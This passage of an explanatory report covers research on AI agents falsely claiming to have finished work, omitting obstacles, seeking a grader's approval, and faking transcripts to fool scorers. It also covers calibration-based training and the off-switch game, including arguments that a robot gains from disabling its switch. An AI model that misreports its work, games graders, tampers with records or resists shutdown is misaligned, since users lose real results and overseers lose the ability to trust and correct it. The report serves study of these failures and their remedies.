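The studies also use different denominators. OverclaimBench's 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews, while Transluce's 1.8% is a share of all sessions. A hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions shows how both results can be right. If the agent leaves part of a job undone in 60 sessions and misleads the user in 48 of those, 18 of them severely, the rate is 80% by the first measure (48 of 60) and 1.8% by the second (18 of 1,000). Smyth and colleagues cite another measure from a study of 20,574 sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made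 up 22.58% of misalignment episodes.

Less severe cases still waste users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examined SWE-chat sessions in which an agent later admitted that a report had been false or unsupported. The most common problem was overstated success. Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes. Unchallenged false reports may have caused more trouble, but the sample excludes them because the agent never admitted to them.

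### Failing to mention obstacles

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

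OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't show that a model meant to deceive.

### Mistake, carelessness or a bid for approval

The three main explanations for a false report are that the agent believes it, summarized its work carelessly, or is trying to satisfy whoever grades the work. Smyth and colleagues chose a criterion that requires no judgement about intent, and their paper doesn't establish whether the models know that their reports are false. The text an agent has already received contains the evidence of what it did, but the agent may not review hundreds of commands before writing its final message.

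Honest miscounting is a poor explanation for most of the false claims. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had lost track of what they had read, those that had missed only a few files should have made the claim more often.

Miscounting should also lead some agents to report that they had read less than they had. OverclaimBench can't detect this because it automatically classifies every run that touched all the files, without using the agent's claims.

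Some false reports look like sincere mistakes. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. When the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, so there was no longer an error to find. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and rebuilt it from memory instead of checking what was on the page.

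There is also some evidence of carelessness. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 sessions. They found that agents' closing summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary doesn't need to list every command, but these summaries drifted back toward the original plan most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it.

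An agent that summarises its plan instead of its actions might claim to have read 240 proofs because it had planned to. Such carelessness is a better explanation for a missing detail than for an emphatic claim such as "not a sample". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not go as far as calling the summaries false, because their own validation check failed.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could encourage false reports. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits to skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. When its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI similarly blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The second possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then have rewarded doing the work and claiming to have done it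 equally, and false claims would appear only later, on more tedious jobs.

Neither account requires the model to think about a grader. As Turner argued about reward in general, training can give a model the habit of reporting success without making it want to be rewarded for doing so.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior. This is the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment on o3 mentioned earlier in connection with reward hacking. The researchers trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

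Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. The researchers repeated the test with versions from an earlier and a later stage of o3's training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
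|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a large difference at the later stage, which suggests that training had made it more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. Those beliefs should have made little difference if the model had broken its promise by mistake or through carelessness. In a separate test, the researchers compared a different model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version's behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

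These results don't show that the agents in OverclaimBench were trying to please a grader. The o3 versions had no safety training, and OpenAI did not release them in that form. The task also measured broken promises, which differ somewhat from false reports of finished work. The difference between the two stages also needs careful interpretation, because both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate well below its starting point, probably by making honesty more prominent.

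The same method could help explain overclaiming. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its grader checks reports against the transcript, and another that the grader reads only the final message. If the second copy made many more false claims, they would most likely be attempts to satisfy the grader. If both copies made the same number, the claims would more likely come from mistakes, carelessness or habit.

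A simpler test is to ask an agent, right after its report, which files it didn't open. If it answers correctly without looking anything up, it already had the information and misreported it. That would rule out a sincere mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was careless or seeking approval.

As with reward hacking, an agent's explanation of its motives and its written reasoning are weaker evidence than its actions. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but mentioned graders in 30% to 32%.

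### Matching the remedy to the cause

Telling the agent to be honest would not have saved Gupta's files, because it had wrongly concluded that the folder existed. Tools that report failures clearly would help prevent such mistakes, as would agents that check the result of each step before starting the next. The main agent can also check subagents' claims against what the subagents opened.

If the problem is careless summaries, software can write part of the report. For example, it can list the files the agent never opened, much as OverclaimBench does. Clear instructions may also be enough, and OpenAI's results with Codex are encouraging. But those results don't explain why the models had left out the obstacles. An instruction to mention obstacles reminds a careless agent to include them, but it also shows an approval-seeking agent how to get approval. In METR's experiment on reward hacking,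 instructions made little difference.

If agents misreport their work to win approval, or because their training rewarded apparent success, developers need to change what they reward. After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody can say how much the training helped without a version that skipped it. The models may also have learned to admit failure only when a task is impossible, which is a narrower lesson than OpenAI intended, and the OverclaimBench reviews were possible but tedious.

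Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's report with its full transcript. This would catch many false reports whatever their cause, but if the comparison is used as a reward, an agent could learn to fake the transcript instead of doing the work. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of faked commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is therefore a reliable check only if the agent cannot alter it.

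## Training that rewards correct answers and training that scores confidence

Developers who want a model to report honestly, including about its confidence, have to reward it for doing so. Much of the training behind current reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives a reward of 1 when an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 when it doesn't. This reward encourages a model to guess, and it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

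### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If it has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever the model has any chance of being correct. The model also earns the same average score whether it says it is 20% sure or completely certain, so the reward doesn't train it to report its confidence accurately.

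The tests that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth uses a ten-point scale but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

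Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Some errors like this begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. The researchers prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. They argue that later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but that the usual scoring discourages this.

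They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3. The abstention experiment described earlier used the same rule, and models kept answering almost everything even when a wrong answer lost 100 points. Stating the penalty in the prompt may therefore have little effect unless training applies it too.

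### Adding a penalty for wrong confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With q for the stated confidence:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. The table shows what a model earns when its answer has a 20% chance of being right.

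| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |

With the correctness reward alone, the average would be 0.2 in every row. With the penalty, the honest 20% earns the most. This holds for any true probability p, because the average reward is:

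p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also does best by choosing that answer.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, but not every proper rule works when combined with a reward for correctness. For a stated confidence q, the logarithmic rule adds ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. If a right answer also earns 1 point, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier score has the same problem if it is the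 whole reward, and Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that trained only for calibration risked teaching models to do this.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with an honest confidence of 20% earns 0.04 on average, which is more than zero, so the model should guess and label the guess as unlikely to be right. The user, or a program with a fixed threshold, then has to decide whether to accept it.

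### What happens to calibration in training

Training that rewards only correct answers can raise a model's confidence faster than its accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, with eight attempts per problem. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of expected calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

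One proposed explanation for overconfidence in models trained to give correct answers is that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn just as much, so the reward neither requires nor discourages such certainty. The model may then be equally certain on new problems where its answer is wrong.

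Reasoning training also makes models less willing to leave a question unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions before and after this training. Accuracy and calibration error here cover only the questions that all the compared models attempted.

| | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
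|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.50 → 0.32 |

All three models attempted far more questions, but calibration clearly worsened in only one and improved in DeepSeek's model. Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause either. Versions of the two Qwen models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 102 and 76 questions unanswered, with calibration errors of 0.69 and 0.64. Tu and colleagues accept that these drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to this kind of training.

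Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also trained the model on maths. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) made the same comparison with Qwen3-8B. The table gives expected calibration errors.

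| Study and training data | Tested on | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani, maths | Maths | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Damani, maths | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Wang, maths | Maths | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Wang, maths | Eight other datasets | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

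Training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar kinds of question but better on the kind used in training. Calibration improved there because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already close to the maximum, not because the model had learned to judge its answers. After training on HotpotQA, the model was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error and Brier score of 0.37 each and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same figures.

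RLCR did better in every row, and on HotpotQA it raised AUROC to 0.69. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. On unfamiliar questions, though, the error was still large, at 0.21 to 0.31.

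Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On maths, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But it generalised less well from HotpotQA to other datasets than RLCR did, and the operator has to run two large models.

Even after RLCR, a model may give high confidence to one answer in one attempt and to a contradictory answer in the next. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. For a feverish patient who was coughing blood, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, its three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 from asking an RLCR model three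 times. But the first diagnosis on its list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer.

### Whether better calibration costs accuracy

By the formula above, the best possible model under RLCR gives its most likely answer and the right confidence, so the penalty doesn't reduce its accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was slightly lower with the penalty than without it, at 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% on maths.

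Ma and colleagues found a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration. They argue that the two aims conflict during training, even if the best final model would satisfy both. An overconfident model still tends to be right more often when it is more confident. Training for accuracy strengthens correct responses, which tend to be the more confident ones, so average confidence rises further. Training for calibration lowers confidence by weakening those same responses, which also weakens some good reasoning.

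Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It also sets a steadier target for the confidence by combining the result of each attempt with the success rate across a group of attempts. If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, each attempt alone gives a target of either 0% or 100%, while the group gives 25%. Across five maths benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and was 4.3% more accurate than RLCR. It reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

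The loss of accuracy may depend on the details of training. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with these methods. In that model, RLCR was slightly more accurate on maths (65.3%) than correctness-only training (64.2%) or DCPO (64.7%). DCPO had a lower calibration error than RLCR on maths and a slightly higher one elsewhere.

### Confidence levels that training rarely tries

Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned that a model learns only from the confidence levels it outputs. They sampled ten responses to each training question from three models, and fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%. If a model outputs "30%" once in a thousand responses, training can almost never reward it for doing so when 30% is right. They prove that the push toward or away from any confidence level is proportional to how often the model uses that level.

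RLCR can therefore lower calibration error by shifting the model's confidence among a few high values. After RLCR, the model was right 39.1% less often on MinervaMath, a difficult maths benchmark, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training. Yet in their final maths tests, AUROC was 0.82 for RLCR and 0.72 for the original model, so the narrow range of confidence seems to limit discrimination without preventing all improvement.

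The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The original model attempts each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's own result. If 10 of the 50 attempts succeed, the success rate is 0.2, so a correct attempt gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The targets still average 0.2 over all 50 attempts. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. The model learns to state its confidence from every example, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

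Starting RLCR from this model reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by nearly 2 points on both. Outside maths, discrimination improved only slightly, from an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.71.

### Training an agent on the final outcome

An agent needs a different kind of confidence, because it can take a sensible step in an attempt that later fails. In October 2026, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its chance of eventually completing the task. It attempted each task six times, and training scored each stated confidence against the final result of that attempt, using versions of the Brier score.

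Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, which were rarer and shorter than failed ones, so stating 5.7% at every step would have removed almost all the calibration error.

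Separate evidence suggests that the agent learned something more useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. When Hathidara had the untrained agent give its single most likely response on 64 tasks, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of every one, so its initial confidence could not distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. After training, first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

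The training method helps explain why this agent improved more at recognising hard tasks than at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. If all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers confidence at every step, but there is no successful attempt to compare with the failures. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. The evidence comes only from small models in text-based simulations, with one training run per version of the reward in ALFWorld.

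### How often leading models guess

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs it. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on a revised version, even though that version drops questions that had become too easy.

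The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model with a high rate usually gives an answer even when it lacks the correct one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose modestly. On the firm's current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two settings of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%.

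Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the best overall score, 67. Together, these figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So even this model gives a wrong answer to roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model answers 12 of 100 questions wrongly and declines 9, its rate is 57%. If it then learns the answers to 5 of the 9, the rate rises to 75%, although it makes no more mistakes than before. The rate is best read alongside accuracy. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists accuracy on this test as 10% of its overall index of model ability and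 a low hallucination rate as another 5%.

These results show how models behave, but not what training produced the differences. The rate also counts a wrong answer the same way whether the model guessed or recalled a fact incorrectly.

### Calibrated to the grader

In the formula for RLCR, p is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. When the grader is wrong, training teaches the model to predict the grader's mistake. Damani and colleagues' grader for HotpotQA accepted only an exact match with the reference answer, so a model could learn to give low confidence to a correct answer because its wording might differ from the reference.

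A grader that accepts bad work is more dangerous. Suppose training used the Django test that passed a faulty patch, and a model produced that patch. If the model stated 100% confidence, it would earn the full reward of 1. If it stated 10%, because the flush command still did nothing, it would earn 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. Repeated training like this would make the model confident in patches that don't do what the user asked. The same can happen with language-model graders, which Kalai and colleagues note may sometimes accept a bluff, and with learned reward models that overrate certain answers.

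A developer could find the problem by having people, or tests not used in training, check a sample of the patches the model was most confident about. Measuring calibration with the grader used in training won't reveal it, because the model's confidence will match the verdicts it learned to predict.

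## A robot deciding whether to leave its off switch working

Overconfidence can also affect whether people get a chance to correct a system. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working if it is unsure whether its plan is good for the human and treats the human's decision as evidence of whether it is.

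### The value of asking

In the game, a robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room for its owner, Alice. The booking is worth U to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Alice knows U. The robot has only beliefs about how likely each value is, and its sole aim is to get the best result for her. It has three options:

- act without asking, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
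- defer, by proposing the action and letting Alice either allow it or switch the robot off

If Alice never makes mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Without her help, the robot can only act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

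gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If U is positive on average, the robot would otherwise act, so asking helps only when U turns out negative and Alice prevents a loss. The gain from asking is the probability that U is negative times the average loss when it is. If U is negative on average, the gain is the probability that U is positive times the average benefit when it is.

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. It disappears when the robot is sure of the sign, even if it is unsure whether the room is worth 5 or 15 to Alice, because her answer could not improve the decision.

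In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in which U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Alice has a 60% chance of liking the room, with an average benefit of 30, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring is worth 8 more because it avoids the 40% chance of booking a room she would dislike, with an average loss of 20.

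The robot gains from waiting because Alice's decision depends on U. She stops the robot 40% of the time, but only when the booking would be bad for her. If lightning disabled the robot just as often, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose instead that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the value of U. Good bookings contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the average if she allows them all, and bad ones subtract 0.4 × 20 = 8 if she allows them all. Therefore:

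value of deferring = 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This is more than 10 as long as e is below 8/26, or about 0.31, so the robot will defer even if Alice is wrong 30% of the time.

A robot that believes U is between 5 and 15 also expects booking to be worth 10. But it considers every refusal a mistake, so deferring is worth 10 − 10e, and it stops deferring at any positive e. The table also includes another of Neth's examples, a robot that is 90% sure Alice would like the room.

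| Robot's belief about U | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no mistakes | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | Any above 0 |

Overconfidence can remove the robot's incentive to defer even when its average estimate is not too high. Suppose the robot believes each booking is worth between 5 and 15 to Alice, but across many bookings the true values are spread evenly from −40 to 60. The robot expects an average of 10, which is correct. But it is certain that Alice will like every room, and she likes only 60% of them, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time, deferring would give an average of 15.4 instead of 10. A developer who checked only the average result would not notice the problem.

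The same calculation applies to other kinds of work. Gemini 3 Pro was on average 99% sure of success before attempting a set of coding tasks, but it succeeded on only 22% of them. If a success gains as much as a failure loses, an agent that is 99% sure of success would stop deferring to a reviewer who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any beliefs and error rates. The robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average benefit if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the human decides correctly in each case.

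Their formula shows that the kind of mistake matters. In Russell's example, deferring is worth 15.6 if Alice wrongly allows 30% of bad bookings but never refuses a good one, and 12.6 if she refuses 30% of good bookings but never allows a bad one. This robot has a reason to disable the switch only if Alice might refuse good bookings. Wrongful approvals alone can't make deferring worse than acting, because if she approved everything, the result would be the same as if the robot had never asked.

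Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate, and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice allows an action worth −2 to her about 45% of the time, but one worth −40 only 2% of the time. In Russell's example, she errs in about 14% of cases and deferring is worth 16.5. If her error rate were 14% whatever the stakes, deferring would be worth 14.4.

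A robot can also be right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good reason to be sure of its task, and the toddler is unlikely to use an off switch well.

### How much uncertainty a robot needs

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows almost nothing about what Alice wants will not know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

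In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a robot that forms beliefs about a person's preferences from examples of their choices. They proved that if the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot has a reason to defer to the person only if it is uncertain about those preferences. In 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 imperfect choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Even rough methods of tracking uncertainty led to decisions close to those of the most accurate method.

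Asking may also have a drawback, such as the time Alice takes to reply. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, a robot that believes U runs from −40 to 60 will still ask, because it expects Alice's answer to add 8. One that believes U runs from −10 to 90 won't, because it expects her answer to add only 0.5. A robot that is certain of U won't ask if asking lowers the payoff at all, even if Alice never makes mistakes.

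The way people express their preferences can make them seem less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options that she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that treats this as a mistake will trust her less and have less reason to defer to her. Letting people say that they can't compare two options would avoid the problem, but developers of language models usually require a choice when they collect comparisons for a reward model.

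### Treating a written reward as evidence

The off-switch game assumes that the robot starts out uncertain. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed, is a way to create suitable uncertainty when designers have written a reward. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of the intended one, and assumes that the designers chose it because it works well in the training environment:

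probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true reward earned in training)

The true reward earned is the average true reward a robot gets by following the written reward, and a larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to infer from the written reward a range of rewards the designer might have intended.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and the training map contains no lava. A reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour on that map. The robot should therefore treat both as possible, even if the designer wrote the one that ignores lava.

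Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose it thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A route across the lava earns 10 plus that amount, and a detour earns 8. The lava route averages 10, so a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot maximise the worst-case reward. In this example, the worst case is 0 for the lava route and 8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

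"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot using inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had matched in training gave different readings for lava, one classing it as grass and the other as the target. In that case, it tended to choose a target that both sensors classed as one.

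In a harder version, the robot had only 50 numerical measurements for each square and no direct signal for lava. The method still worked well when the designers based the reward directly on those measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

This caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. The robot also needs to consider rewards close to the intended one and know how the designers chose the written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, but real errors may not.

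The method also assumes that the written reward worked reasonably well in training, so it may not have helped the CoastRunners boat. If the designers had chosen the points for that course, a robot using this method would tend to infer that they wanted it to circle the lagoon.

### Once the robot has learned enough

A robot's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty, which it can reduce by learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that such learning removes the safeguard in capable systems.

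Suppose a robot is unsure which of three goals is right and begins to pursue the first. It sees its programmers reach for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely to be right. The programmers know which goal is right but would pursue it less effectively than the robot could. The table uses invented values, with 100 for the best possible result.

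| Robot's option | If goal 2 is right | If goal 3 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue goal 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue goal 3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Divide its effort between them | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The robot resists shutting down only because it has the last option. Expecting to learn later is enough reason for it to keep itself running now, even if it hasn't finished learning.

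The same thing can happen in the hotel example. If the robot could learn U exactly by reading Alice's old messages, it would book only good rooms and earn an average of 18. If Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, deferring earns an average of 15.4, so the robot would rather disable the switch, read the messages and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn more about U only from the human's use of the switch.

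Making the robot's uncertainty about its goal impossible to resolve does not help. If no observation could show the robot which goal is right, seeing people reach for the switch could not either. The robot would choose the plan with the best average across the possible goals, as if that average were a fixed goal. It has reason to defer to people only if their behaviour reveals the goal, and it can then learn the goal from that behaviour.

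So far, the robot's resistance doesn't harm people, because the robot learns the right goal and achieves more than they could. Resistance becomes dangerous when the right goal is not among those the robot is considering.

### A correct belief about the wrong target

Yudkowsky argues that a robot can correctly become certain of what its target is even though people defined that target wrongly. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* points out that learning corrects the robot's mistakes about the target but not the mistakes people made in defining it.

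For example, designers might define the target as whatever human brains want most. At first the robot knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about the target. Later it scans a brain in detail and learns the target exactly. Under the designers' definition, the best outcome is giving people heroin. Because the robot is correct about the target as defined, it learns nothing new from a shout of "stop!", and people lose the protection that its uncertainty had given them against the flawed definition.

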